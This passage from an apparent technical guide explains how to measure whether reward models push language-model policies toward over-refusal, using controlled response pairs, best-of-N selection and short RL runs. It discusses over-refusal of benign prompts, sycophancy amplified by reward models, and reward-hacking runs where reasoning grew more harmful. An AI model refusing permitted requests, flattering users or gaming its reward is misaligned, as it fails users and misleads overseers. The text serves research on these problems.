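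RM-Bench's benign pairs have a similar weakness. One prompt is a question about how to bomb an enemy base in the video game Battlefield 3. The over-cautious refusal warns that advice about violence in a game could lead to real-world harm, and recommends teamwork and fair play instead. A real policy's over-refusals may be less absurd and so more likely to score highly. Accuracy on such pairs could easily overstate how well a reward model handles refusals in practice.

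### Reward models' preference for familiar text

The language model that wrote a response affects its score even when the models write equally well, because reward models slightly favour text from the model they were built on. To test this, Malik and colleagues collected responses from eight language models to 977 prompts. Each reward model scored all eight responses to a prompt, and the team converted the scores to ranks to compare reward models with different scales. Because every reward model judged the same responses, differences in quality alone could not explain why reward models with different bases ranked them differently.

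Reward models built on Tulu ranked Tulu's responses higher than reward models built on Llama or Qwen did. Llama-based and Qwen-based reward models likewise ranked responses from their own families higher. The effect was small but statistically significant, and it remained among reward models with the same training data. Tulu's preference data, which includes some of Tulu's own responses, also increased the preference for Tulu's text.

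Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, measured familiarity on a continuous scale. For each of 4,800 responses, they computed how probable the text was under a given language model, compared with the median for a panel of other models. A response that is unusually probable under Qwen, for example, counts as Qwen-like. They did this for ten language models and correlated the values with scores from five reward models. The average correlation was weak, at about 0.1 in absolute value, but some were between 0.2 and 0.4, which corresponds to roughly 4% to 16% of the variance in how a reward model ranks responses. Some correlations were positive and others negative, so a reward model may favour one language model's style and penalise another's.

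Neither experiment concerned refusals, but if a Llama-based reward model compares a refusal written by Llama with an answer written by Qwen, part of the score gap may come from authorship. Malik and colleagues used responses from many language models to keep their benchmark fair to reward models built on different base models. This works best if each language model is as likely to supply the better response as the worse one. That is hard to arrange for the safety items, because careful models supply more of the refusals and less careful models supply more of the harmful answers.

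### Pairs that differ in one feature

One way to address these problems is to make pairs of responses that differ in only one feature, so the tester knows what caused any difference in score. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) did this for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user and vagueness.

They had a language model rewrite an ordinary response to increase one feature, for instance by adding jargon. The model may also change other things, such as correcting grammar or smoothing the phrasing, so they had it rewrite the new version again with the feature removed. They compared the two rewrites and left out the original, so that any general effects of rewriting would be present in both.

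The team made 100 such pairs for each feature and collected three human judgments on each pair. They then calculated skew, which is how often a model preferred the version with more of the feature, and miscalibration, which is how often its choice differed from the majority human judgment. The reward models' choices differed from the majority on 39.4% of the pairs on average, and on more than half of those about jargon or vagueness. Averaged across the features, having more of a feature correlated at +0.36 with a strong reward model's preferences and at −0.12 with people's.

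A reward model's skew towards one kind of response does not by itself prove that the model is wrong, because people may share the preference. The models preferred responses formatted as lists in 89.5% of the relevant pairs, but people usually preferred them too, and miscalibration for lists was only about 15%. A test for refusals therefore needs a standard for judging the responses to each prompt, as well as a count of preferences.

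Fein and colleagues tested four recent reward models and an older one against facts, mostly using questions with a known answer. In one experiment, Llama 3.1 8B wrote correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems, then lengthened the correct ones from an average of 171 words to 477. The older reward model favoured the longer solutions. Several newer ones favoured shorter solutions, and more often chose a short wrong solution over a correct one when the correct one was long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect.

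In another experiment, they changed only the opening of an answer, from a direct statement to "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". When the correct answer carried this phrase and the incorrect one did not, the reward models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. All five models also preferred a confident wrong answer to a hesitant wrong one. Of these tests, this one is the most similar to a test of refusals, because cautious answers often include similar phrases. A reward model that penalises hesitation might also penalise a careful but complete answer to a borderline question.

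Neither team tested refusals, which are harder to test. A language model can add a list or a hesitant phrase to an answer and leave the information intact, but turning an answer into a refusal removes most of the content and also changes the length, tone and usefulness. A tester can vary the wording of a refusal, for instance by adding an apology or a reason, but that would show which refusals score higher, not whether refusals score higher than answers.

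Fein and colleagues' test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, suggests a way round this. They kept the possible answers fixed and added the user's suggested answer to the prompt. They included only questions for which the reward model had scored the correct answer highest without a suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the reward models favoured it in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model.

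A tester could do the same for refusals by changing one word of a benign prompt. Take an explanation of how to end a Python process and a refusal that says only "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." The tester scores both after a question about how to "kill" the process, and again after the same question with "stop". The scores might look like this:

| Wording of the prompt | Explanation | Refusal | Explanation minus refusal |
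|---|---|---|---|
| "kill" | 1.2 | 1.5 | −0.3 |
| "stop" | 2.6 | −0.4 | 3.0 |

In these invented figures, the word "kill" shifts the score difference by 3.3 points in favour of refusal. The explanation is longer than the refusal and may come from another author, but these differences are the same under either wording, so they cancel out if they affect the scores equally in both rows. The tester can repeat this with other pairs of words and prompts to see whether the effect is general.

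Ordinary samples from a policy cannot support such a conclusion. Suppose that a policy's refusals score higher than its answers on the "kill" prompt. The word may be the cause, but the reward model may also favour short or polite responses, or penalise mistakes in the answers. More samples would measure the difference more precisely without revealing its cause, because the policy's refusals would still be shorter and more polite than its answers. Statistical adjustment can help if the samples include enough long refusals and short answers, but only for features that the tester thought to measure. Controlled pairs hold the unmeasured features constant too, to the extent that the rewriting succeeds. They also let a tester run the same comparison on different reward models and include responses that a particular policy would rarely write.

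Knowing the cause also makes it easier to correct the reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on additional pairs in which the worse response had more of an unwanted feature. Average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change in RewardBench scores. Without retraining, Fein and colleagues used controlled pairs to find a direction in a reward model's internal activations that corresponded to a feature, and then subtracted it. This reduced the length and hesitation biases. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell only from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length correction and did not fall after the hesitation correction. The method did not work for sycophancy, because removing the tendency to agree with wrong suggestions also weakened the tendency to agree with correct ones.

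A preference for refusals could be just as difficult to remove, because a reward model needs to score refusals highly on harmful prompts. Corrections can also go too far. Bharadwaj and colleagues' extra training increased miscalibration from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery and from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists. A developer who adds pairs to reduce over-refusal should therefore retest the reward model on both harmful and benign prompts.

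## Selecting the best of N samples from the policy

Best-of-N selection draws its candidates from the policy, so the result reflects which responses the policy gives and how often. Without any training, the tester can use it to measure how strongly the reward model pushes towards refusals.

### The procedure

A tester can measure the push in six steps:

1. Collect a set of benign prompts and a set of harmful ones, and analyse them separately.
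2. Sample M responses to each prompt from the starting policy, using the system prompt and temperature (the setting that controls randomness) planned for training.
3. Label each response as a refusal or not, with people, a classifier or a language model as the judge.
4. Score each response with the reward model.
5. For several values of N, calculate how often a refusal has the highest score among N responses, and average over the prompts.
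6. Subtract the refusal share at N = 1, where there is no selection. The difference is the push at that N.

For step 5, the tester could draw N responses at random from the pool, keep the best one and repeat many times. It is faster and less noisy to average over every possible set of N responses. Sort the M responses from lowest to highest score. The response in position i wins a set when the other N − 1 members all come from the i − 1 positions below it, so

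refusal share at N = sum over all refusals of C(i − 1, N − 1) / C(M, N)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. In the earlier example, two of 20 responses to the Python question were refusals. Suppose they have the highest and eighth-highest scores, so they are in positions 20 and 13. At N = 4, the top refusal has the highest score in 969 of the 4,845 possible sets and the other does in 220, so the refusal share rises from 10% to 24.5%.

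*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the same kind of estimator for average scores. This estimator assumes that no two responses tie, but policies often repeat a refusal word for word. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a version that handles repeats. If L responses score below the repeated one and E score at or below it, including all its copies, it is selected from C(E, N) − C(L, N) of the sets of N. The paper tests its methods on school mathematics, where the outcome is a correct answer, but the formula works equally well with a refusal label.

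The estimate becomes fragile when N is close to M. At N = 16 in the example, the top refusal alone is selected in 80% of the sets. If it had ranked second, the estimate would be 17%. Averaging over many prompts and using a pool several times larger than the largest N both help.

### Reusing the pool and adding error bars

Sampling and labelling don't involve the reward model, so the tester only has to do them once. To test another reward model, the tester scores the stored responses with it, and results for other values of N can be calculated from the same scores. Malik and colleagues reused one pool of 16 responses per prompt for all 113 of their reward models. Sharing a pool also makes comparisons between reward models fairer, because none of them gets an easier set of responses by luck.

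The choice of prompts adds chance variation that more responses per prompt cannot remove. A tester can estimate this variation with the bootstrap. For a set of 250 prompts, this means drawing 250 at random with replacement and recalculating the push. After perhaps 2,000 repeats, the middle 95% of the results gives an approximate confidence interval. Each repeat should use the same prompts for N = 1 and N = 16, so that differences in difficulty cancel, and the same prompts for every reward model being compared. Related prompts should stay together. In OR-Bench, for instance, several benign prompts can come from one harmful original, so the tester should resample the originals and keep all the prompts derived from each.

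A tester who tries many values of N and reports only the largest shift toward refusals will tend to exaggerate the effect. Schweisthal and colleagues solve this problem by constructing confidence bounds that hold for all the chosen values of N at once. Such bounds don't account for mistakes by the judge. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026), a study of methods for finding the neurons behind refusals, acknowledges this limitation for its own refusal rates.

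### How far selection can move the refusal share

Suppose the policy refuses a prompt with probability p. If the reward model scores every refusal above every answer, best-of-N selects a refusal unless all N samples are answers, so the share of refusals among selected responses is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If it scores every refusal below every answer, best-of-N selects a refusal only when all N samples are refusals, so the share is p^N. With p = 0.05 and N = 16, these limits are about 56% and practically zero.

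| Refusal share at N = 1 | Possible range at N = 4 | Possible range at N = 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% to 3.9% | 0% to 14.9% |
| 5% | 0% to 18.5% | 0% to 56.0% |
| 50% | 6.3% to 93.8% | 0% to 100% |
| 95% | 81.5% to 100% | 44.0% to 100% |

The last row is typical of harmful prompts. Even with a reward model that always favours harmful compliance, this policy would still refuse 44% of the time at N = 16, so the remaining refusals aren't evidence of a good reward model.

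The tester should work out the limits for each prompt and then average them, because policies with the same overall refusal share can have different limits. If a policy refuses every prompt 5% of the time, selection can raise its overall refusal share from 5% to 56%. If it always refuses one prompt in 20 and never refuses the others, its overall share is also 5%, but selection cannot change it.

Between the limits, the result depends on how the responses rank. Let u be the fraction of the policy's responses that score no higher than a given response. The best of N samples has a rank of u or less only if all N samples do, which has probability u^N when there are no ties. Responses of rank u are therefore N·u^(N−1) times as common among winners as among ordinary samples. At N = 16, the very best response becomes 16 times as common, while a response of middling rank almost disappears. Shapira,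 Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove that for any behaviour, and so for refusal,

push = Cov(refusal, N·u^(N−1))

This is Price's equation again, with N·u^(N−1) as the fitness. At N = 2 it simplifies to p(1 − p)(2a − 1), where a is the probability that a random refusal outscores a random answer from the same policy to the same prompt. Best-of-2 selection is therefore a pairwise test on the policy's own responses. Larger N gives more weight to the highest-ranked responses.

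Because only ranks matter, a tester can compare reward models without the common scale that Zheng and colleagues needed to compare average scores for their five response types. The drawback is that selection ignores the size of the gaps between scores. If a reward model scored refusals very slightly above answers, best-of-N selection would favour refusals as strongly as possible, but training with a KL penalty would hardly change the policy.

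Whether best-of-N selection raises or lowers the refusal share can also depend on N. The earlier example policy refuses 20% of the time and adds a full explanation to one answer in ten. Its reward model scores full explanations highest, then refusals, then bare commands. A refusal is therefore selected when the N samples include at least one refusal and no full explanation, which has probability 0.92^N − 0.72^N. The refusal share rises from 20% to 47% at N = 6, falls to 26% at N = 16, and is below 20% from N = 20 onwards. A tester who tried only N = 4 would conclude that this reward model causes over-refusal, while one who tried only N = 64 would conclude that it eliminates over-refusal. Reporting a curve over many values of N avoids this problem.

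Some reward models give only a few distinct scores. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) analyses the extreme case, a scorer that can only accept or reject. Once N is large enough for the scorer to accept at least one response almost every time, selection amounts to picking an accepted response at random, and increasing N further has almost no effect. Suppose the policy refuses 20% of the time, and the scorer accepts 60% of its refusals and 90% of its answers. The refusal share then settles at about 14% rather than approaching zero. Language models acting as judges may behave somewhat like this, since Malik and colleagues found that these judges often gave several candidates the same rating on a ten-point scale.

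### Comparing selection with reinforcement learning

KL divergence offers a common scale for selection and training. For best-of-N selection, it is the average of ln(N·u^(N−1)) over the winning responses, which equals ln N plus N − 1 times the average of ln u. That average is −1/N, so

KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N

which is about 1.8 nats at N = 16 and 3.2 at N = 64. (A nat is the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural ones.) *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a full derivation.

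The formula is exact only when there are no ties, and otherwise it is an upper bound. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives the example of a policy that has only two responses and produces each half the time. The exact divergence is then ln 2 − h(1/2^N), where h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. This never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula's value grows without limit as N increases. Best-of-N selection may therefore shift a policy that keeps repeating a few stock refusals much less than the formula suggests.

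In 2022, Gao and colleagues used KL divergence to compare best-of-N selection with reinforcement learning, with models from the GPT-3 series. They used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human judgment, trained smaller reward models to imitate its choices, optimised policies against the smaller models, and measured the results with the large one. Under both methods, quality first rose and then fell as the optimisation grew stronger. Quality followed d(α − βd) for best-of-N selection and d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence and α and β are fitted constants (this β is not the weight of the KL penalty). They worked out the best-of-N formula from data up to N = 1,000, and it also predicted results up to N = 60,000. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) derived the dependence on the square root from theory.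 These results concern general quality, not refusals.

Gao and colleagues warn against treating a training run and best-of-N selection as equally strong because they have the same KL divergence. In their experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than selection to achieve the same improvement, partly because a policy can change in many ways unrelated to the reward. Equal divergence also doesn't imply equal limits on refusals. Best-of-16 selection, which has a divergence of 1.8 nats, can raise a refusal share of 5% to 56% at most. A trained policy with the same divergence could in principle reach 78%, if it changed only how often it refused.

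Best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning looked more alike when the team compared them at the same score from the reward model being optimised. A tester can do the same by choosing the N at which the selected responses have the same average reward as the trained policy's responses. The stored pool already contains the scores needed for this.

### Benchmarks in "best-of-N format"

Some benchmarks use the name "best-of-N" for a different kind of test. In *RMB*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) collected responses from 14 language models and had GPT-4 rate them. Each item in their best-of-N set has a winning response and at least two losing ones, and a reward model passes only if it scores the winner above every loser. This is harder than ranking pairs. On harmful prompts, Starling-RM-34B got 79.5% of pairs right but 67.4% of these lists, and Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 66.1% to 29.9%. The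 labels capture more than whether a response refuses or complies, since one harmless response can be better than another.

RewardBench 2 uses a similar format, with one correct response among four. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduces CARB, a cultural awareness benchmark that also uses a similar format. CARB has 8,576 items across four domains, including safety.

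All three benchmarks use fixed, curated sets of more than two responses from a collection of other models, and they report accuracy. They involve no policy whose refusal share could rise or fall. N also has a different role, since increasing it makes a benchmark item harder but makes the optimisation stronger in real best-of-N selection.

Three groups ran best-of-N selection to check whether their benchmark scores were useful. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and performance after best-of-16 selection on capability tasks. Zhang and colleagues tested 20 reward models on cultural tasks, with 16 responses per prompt. Zhou and colleagues come closest to testing refusals. Their benchmark predicted best-of-N performance better than RewardBench did across several test sets, including AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. However, AdvBench contains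 no benign prompts, so it cannot detect over-refusal, and neither can RewardBench 2's safety items.

### Biases that selection has revealed

Nobody seems to have published a full best-of-N study of refusals on both benign and harmful prompts. The best precedents concern sycophancy.

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested the reward model Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They sampled 32 responses per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, and selected the best of N for N = 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 32. They measured three kinds of sycophancy: praising work more when the user likes it, giving wrong answers that the user suggested, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. For comparison, they made a less sycophantic reward model by adding an opening exchange in which the user asks for truthful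 responses.

Selection with the original reward model reduced the second and third kinds of sycophancy, but selection with the altered version consistently yielded less sycophantic responses from the same policy. The original was therefore still rewarding sycophancy more than necessary, which the reduction alone would not have shown. A similar comparison would be useful for refusals, because a reward model may lower the share of refusals on benign prompts and still leave many more than another reward model would.

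The team also tracked sycophancy during the reinforcement learning run that produced Claude 2. The model repeated the user's mistake about a poem more often as that run progressed, although best-of-N selection had made this less common. The run used a different policy and mix of prompts, either of which could explain the reversal. Best-of-N selection on one policy therefore cannot be assumed to predict the result of training another.

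In a further experiment, Sharma and colleagues instructed the helpful-only model to defend misconceptions and drew 4,096 responses for each one. For the hardest misconceptions, the reward model's top choice was still sycophantic in about 75% of cases. An ideal selector, which always picks a truthful response when one exists, would have picked a sycophantic one in about 25% of cases. That 25% is due to the policy, which produced no truthful response to select, and the remaining 50 percentage points are due to the reward model. The limits p^N and 1 − (1 − p)^N allow the same separation for refusals.

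*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) later traced sycophancy through the training stages of several fully open models and found that it arose mainly in pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, with preference training playing a secondary role. This doesn't contradict the best-of-N results, which measure a reward model's effect from a given starting point.

Shapira and colleagues tested whether the reward gap between two kinds of response predicts which kind becomes more common under best-of-N selection. For each prompt containing a user's false belief, they had a language model write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the team ran best-of-N selection with a different policy, sycophancy increased with N on those prompts and decreased on the others. The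 reward gap measured on one model's responses therefore predicted the direction of change in another model's, at least for groups of prompts. The same design would suit refusals well, because testers can instruct a model to write as many refusals and answers as they need.

Selection can also show whether a correction to a reward model works. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, edited the final layer of a reward model to reduce its preference for features such as length and agreement with the user. They then used the original and edited versions to select from the same pool of candidates, so any difference in the selected responses came from the edit. The responses selected with the edited version were less verbose and less sycophantic, but of similar quality. Policies trained against the edited version changed in the same direction, so selection and reinforcement learning agreed,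 unlike in the Claude 2 study.

### Which policy to sample from

Selection can change the refusal share only on prompts where the N samples include both refusals and answers. If the policy refuses each prompt 5% of the time, 16 samples will include a refusal for about 56% of prompts, and the other prompts provide no evidence of how the reward model scores this policy's refusals. Testers who report a change in refusal share should therefore also report how many prompts had both kinds of response.

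Malik and colleagues had a similar problem with capability tasks. They tried three well-trained models as generators, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, but these got so many answers right that it made little difference which answer a reward model selected. Results on different tasks also stopped correlating. They settled on Tulu 3 8B SFT, a weaker model from an earlier stage of training, because its 16 responses varied more in quality.

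That was a sensible choice for ranking reward models in general, but it is less suitable for a developer who wants to know what will happen to a particular policy, because another generator may write different refusals and different answers. If the developer's policy almost never refuses benign prompts, replacing it with a more cautious model would produce a measurable push, but that result would not describe the developer's own policy. The developer can still use the cautious model as a second test if the report presents the two results separately.

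A pool with no refusals also doesn't show that refusals are equally unlikely on every prompt. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) took 658 rewritten prompts on which a phrase search had found no refusals and compared the probability of the sentence "I can't fulfill that request" with its probability on the original prompts. The sentence was more likely on the rewritten prompt in 99.7% of cases, and its average log-probability rose from −24.5 to −8.4. Even −8.4 corresponds to only about one response in 4,300, so an ordinary pool would almost certainly miss the change. Finding refusals this rare requires other methods, such as deliberately prompting for them.

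### When the judge mislabels responses

Suppose a judge correctly labels 90% of refusals and wrongly labels 5% of other responses as refusals. If these error rates are the same before and after selection, the measured change in the refusal rate is 0.90 − 0.05 = 0.85 times the true change. The judge would measure a real increase of 10 percentage points as 8.5, which is a tolerable error and doesn't reverse the direction of the change.

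However, the judge's error rates may change under selection, because the reward model can favour the responses that the judge mislabels. Suppose a policy never refuses a benign prompt but opens a tenth of its answers with "I can't be sure, but". A search for the phrase "I can't" would label those answers as refusals. If the reward model always scores them highest, the apparent refusal share rises from 10% to 81% at N = 16, while the true share stays at zero. The opposite mistake can hide a real increase in refusals if the reward model favours polite refusals that avoid the usual phrases.

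High temperatures make phrase searches even less reliable. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026) studied harmful prompts that Qwen2.5-7B refuses when it always picks the most likely next token. Of 91 such refusals, 87 began "I'm sorry, but I". At a temperature of 2, which is unusually high, 43% of samples deviated from the usual opening within four tokens, and about half of those no longer matched any known refusal phrase. Some of these may have complied and others may have refused in new words, but a phrase search cannot distinguish the two.

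Whether partial compliance counts as refusal can matter more than the judge's accuracy. *OPIUM* (2026), which presents a method for limiting over-refusal by adjusting a model's internal activations, sorted responses to 318 benign prompts into direct refusals, safe partial compliance and full compliance. For one model, the refusal share was 38.7% if partial compliance counted as refusal and 5.7% if it counted as compliance. A reward model that favours partial compliance would therefore appear to increase refusals under the first count and reduce them under the second.

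A graded scale lets the tester check whether the result depends on what counts as a refusal. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) includes judge instructions that define five levels, from no refusal, through partial and standard refusals, to a response that declines even safe related requests. After labelling the stored pool this way, the tester can recalculate the push towards or away from refusals with the cut-off at each level. If the direction stays the same, the result doesn't depend on the choice of cut-off.

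People can also correct the judge without labelling the whole pool. Suppose the judge is a classifier that labels every response, and a person labels one randomly chosen response per prompt. The method of Schweisthal and colleagues starts from the classifier's estimate. For each prompt, it then adds the person's label minus the classifier's, multiplied by an estimate of the weight N·u^(N−1). On average, this removes the classifier's bias, however bad the classifier is. It also adds noise, because most randomly chosen responses rank too low to get much weight. At N = 16, 250 human labels carry about as much information as 30 equally weighted ones. Having people label the winning responses directly may be more efficient, but another reward model will pick different winners, which will need their own labels.

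## Short reinforcement learning runs

A short reinforcement learning run trains a copy of the policy against the reward model, whereas best-of-N selection leaves the policy unchanged. The tester can therefore see how the share of refusals changes as the policy learns. This is closer to how developers will use the reward model, but it takes much more compute, and the details of the training can change the result.

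### The procedure

The tester first divides the benign and harmful prompts into a training set and a held-out set. Related prompts should stay on the same side of the split. The tester then makes two copies of the starting policy, trains one against the reward model and keeps the other as the reference for the KL penalty.

The tester saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current policy, about every ten training steps. Each checkpoint generates several responses to every held-out prompt, and the same judge labels them all. The tester also uses these responses to estimate the checkpoint's KL divergence from the starting policy.

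Plotting refusal share against KL divergence gives one curve for benign prompts and one for harmful prompts. The change in refusal share from the start of a curve to any later point shows how far training has pushed the policy towards or away from refusing. KL divergence is a better horizontal axis than the number of steps, because a higher learning rate moves the policy further with each step. It should also be measured separately for the two kinds of prompt, since a policy can change a lot on harmful prompts and hardly at all on benign ones, which an overall average can hide.

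### How the algorithm affects the push

Most runs use proximal policy optimisation (PPO) or group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which differ mainly in what they compare each response's score with.

PPO trains a second network to predict the reward. It makes a response's words more likely if the response scores higher than predicted, and less likely if it scores lower. A limit called clipping discourages large changes in any one update. GRPO has no second network. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt, often eight, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly the update favours or discourages each response.

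GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a group's scores, which can turn a very slight preference for refusals into a strong push towards them. Suppose one response in a group of eight is a refusal with a score of 1, and the other seven are answers with a score of 0. The refusal's advantage is 2.65 and each answer's is −0.38. The advantages would be the same if the refusal had scored only 0.01, whereas PPO without such rescaling would hardly respond to so small a difference. The KL penalty does little to prevent this, because GRPO doesn't normally rescale the penalty along with the scores. A tester should use the algorithm and rescaling method planned for the full training run.

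Like best-of-N selection, GRPO can compare refusals with answers directly only when a group contains both. If the policy refuses 5% of the time, about a third of groups of eight will contain both. The other groups can affect the refusal share only through what the policy learns from other responses.

### What training adds to selection

Best-of-16 selection can make a response at most 16 times as common, so a type of response that starts at 0.1% cannot exceed 1.6%. Training has no such limit, because the policy produces new samples after every update and small increases compound. If each step raises the odds of a response by 10%, then 60 steps raise them about 300-fold, which takes the response from 0.1% to 23%. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found in *It's Just a Small Weapon* that a GRPO run of this length could make a rare harmful behaviour common on prompts outside the training set.

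Training can also spread a behaviour from one kind of prompt to another. Real policies use the same weights for every prompt, so an update that makes a policy more likely to refuse a harmful request can also make it more likely to refuse a benign one. The log-odds formula leaves out this effect because it treats each prompt separately.

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, trained a language model with 1.5 billion parameters to reason about safety before answering. In early runs, they used only harmful prompts and rewarded any harmless response. The reward soon reached its maximum, the responses became much shorter, and the model began to refuse harmless and ambiguous prompts too. The reward was never applied to harmless prompts in these runs, so it could not have directly favoured refusing them. Best-of-N selection with the same reward on harmful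 prompts would not have revealed the problem, because refusing those prompts was correct.

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) offers an explanation for this kind of spread, based on supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. Harmful training prompts contain cues that are not harmful in themselves, and the model learns to refuse prompts that contain them. Words such as "inject", "drop" and "execute" are ordinary in database programming but suspicious elsewhere. Adding general-purpose instructions to the training data did not prevent over-refusal in a Llama 2 model, but adding benign prompts with the same cues kept it much lower. If the full run will include benign prompts that resemble the harmful ones, the test run should therefore include them too.

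To find out whether refusals have spread from harmful prompts to benign ones, a tester can train one copy of the policy only on benign prompts and another only on harmful prompts. If the first copy starts refusing benign prompts, the reward model's scores on those prompts are the likely cause. If only the second copy does, the refusals have spread, and correcting those scores may not be enough unless the full run also trains on benign prompts.

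### OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards

The most detailed published runs on this question are in the OpenAI paper *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024), which compared three ways of training a chatbot with PPO. The first used a reward model trained only on comparisons of helpfulness, with no unsafe requests in its data. The second added safety comparisons, based on responses that people had rated from 1 to 7 under detailed instructions. The third kept the helpfulness reward model and added a rule-based score. A language model judged whether each response fitted short descriptions such as "contains an apology" or "refuses", and a simple formula combined these judgments into the score.

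The results below are for policies of about GPT-4's size. In the human evaluation, members of the research team labelled responses to 283 prompts that the policy should answer and 70 that it should refuse. They did not know which policy had written each response. The automated evaluation used a larger set of internal prompts.

| Training | Over-refusal (human labels) | Unsafe content (human labels) | Over-refusal (automated) | Unsafe content (automated) |
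|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 1.9% | 6.4% | 2.2% | 13.0% |
| Human safety data | 15.3% | 0% | 15.6% | 1.0% |
| Rule-based rewards | 3.0% | 2.7% | 5.1% | 6.1% |

Of the first two runs, the one whose reward model was trained on safety comparisons had an over-refusal rate about 13 percentage points higher. The runs also differed in their fine-tuning examples and reinforcement learning prompts, so the gap combines three effects. Mu and colleagues isolated the effect of the reward better in a further run on a smaller policy, where they kept the human safety data, fine-tuning examples and prompts, and added the rule-based score to the reward. Over-refusal fell by 16 percentage points.

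The measured refusal rate also depended heavily on the choice of held-out prompts. The policy trained with human safety data refused 15.6% of the benign prompts in the automated evaluation but only 4.5% of 198 safe prompts from XSTest, so testing on XSTest alone would have made the problem look much milder.

In an earlier attempt with the human data, the policy achieved a perfect safety score but refused every benign prompt in the evaluation set. Mu and colleagues traced this to the comparisons used to train the reward model. Only a third of the benign prompts came with an example of a bad refusal, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The imbalance caused this even though safety comparisons made up only 1% of the reward model's training data. The team fixed the problem by replacing one of the weaker responses to each benign prompt with a refusal from a list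 of about 50.

On benign prompts, the faulty reward model gave refusals almost the same average score as helpful answers. Under weak optimisation, such a small gap alone would do little to push the policy towards either. A plausible explanation is that the policy learned to refuse harmful prompts, then began refusing benign ones too, and the difference in scores was too small to prevent this. The team discovered the problem only after a PPO run, but they could have found the narrow gap without any training by comparing average scores for prepared answers and refusals.

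### Changing refusals without changing the reward

Mu and colleagues also varied the training prompts while keeping the reward the same. By default, they used each safety prompt once, with equal numbers of prompts to refuse and prompts to answer. Increasing the share of safety prompts made the policy safer but also made it over-refuse slightly more. Changing the ratio between prompts to refuse and prompts to answer showed a clear trade-off, with safety and over-refusal rising or falling together. They present these results in graphs, without exact figures in the text.

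The same reward model can produce different amounts of over-refusal depending on the prompts used in the run. If a developer tests one reward model on mostly harmful prompts and another on a balanced mix, the first may look biased toward refusal even if the two models are identical.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a safety run with five harmful prompts for each harmless one and a judge designed to score responses to both. After the run, the model refused harmful requests 8.3% more often and complied with harmless ones 10.5% less often than before reinforcement learning, both in relative terms. The next training stage largely reversed the drop in compliance. The prompt mix may have contributed to the over-refusal, but the team did not report a run with a different mix, so the judge could equally be responsible.

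The size of the policy also affects the results. In earlier versions of Beam, the developers increased the policy in the safety run from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters and kept the data and training recipe fixed. The over-refusal rate fell by 48.7% in relative terms, but the pass rate on harmful requests also fell by 3.1%.

*Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, June 2026) provides a subtler example. Kim and Kumar wanted a model to consider harmful interpretations of a request in its reasoning and then give a safe answer. On harmful prompts, they rewarded harmful reasoning, up to a cap, and safe final answers. On harmless prompts, they rewarded helpful answers, using a Skywork reward model and a second model that checked for refusals. They summed the rewards for each response and trained with GRPO.

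The final answers to harmful prompts soon became about as safe as they could be. The reasoning kept growing more harmful, because that was the only way left to increase the reward. On harmless prompts, the reasoning then also became more harmful and the answers less helpful, even though the reward for those prompts discouraged refusals. Kim and Kumar explain that harmful and harmless prompts shared one KL budget, so the continuing changes on harmful prompts affected the harmless ones and made over-refusal worse.

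Kim and Kumar's explanation, that the prompts share a KL budget, is reasonable but incomplete. If a policy could change its response to each prompt independently, a KL penalty would not create a trade-off between prompts, because the best response to one would not depend on any other. The interference must come at least partly from the shared weights. They did not test a separate KL penalty for each kind of prompt, which would have helped show how much the shared budget contributed.

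Their solution does show that the scorers were not the problem. They kept the same scorers, prompts and starting policy, but applied the reward for reasoning only to the reasoning and the reward for the answer only to the answer. The harmfulness of the reasoning then levelled off. On a combined measure of safety and compliance, where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.930, compared with 0.910 when they added the rewards together. The combined measure doesn't show how much of this improvement came from fewer refusals.

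### Safe completions

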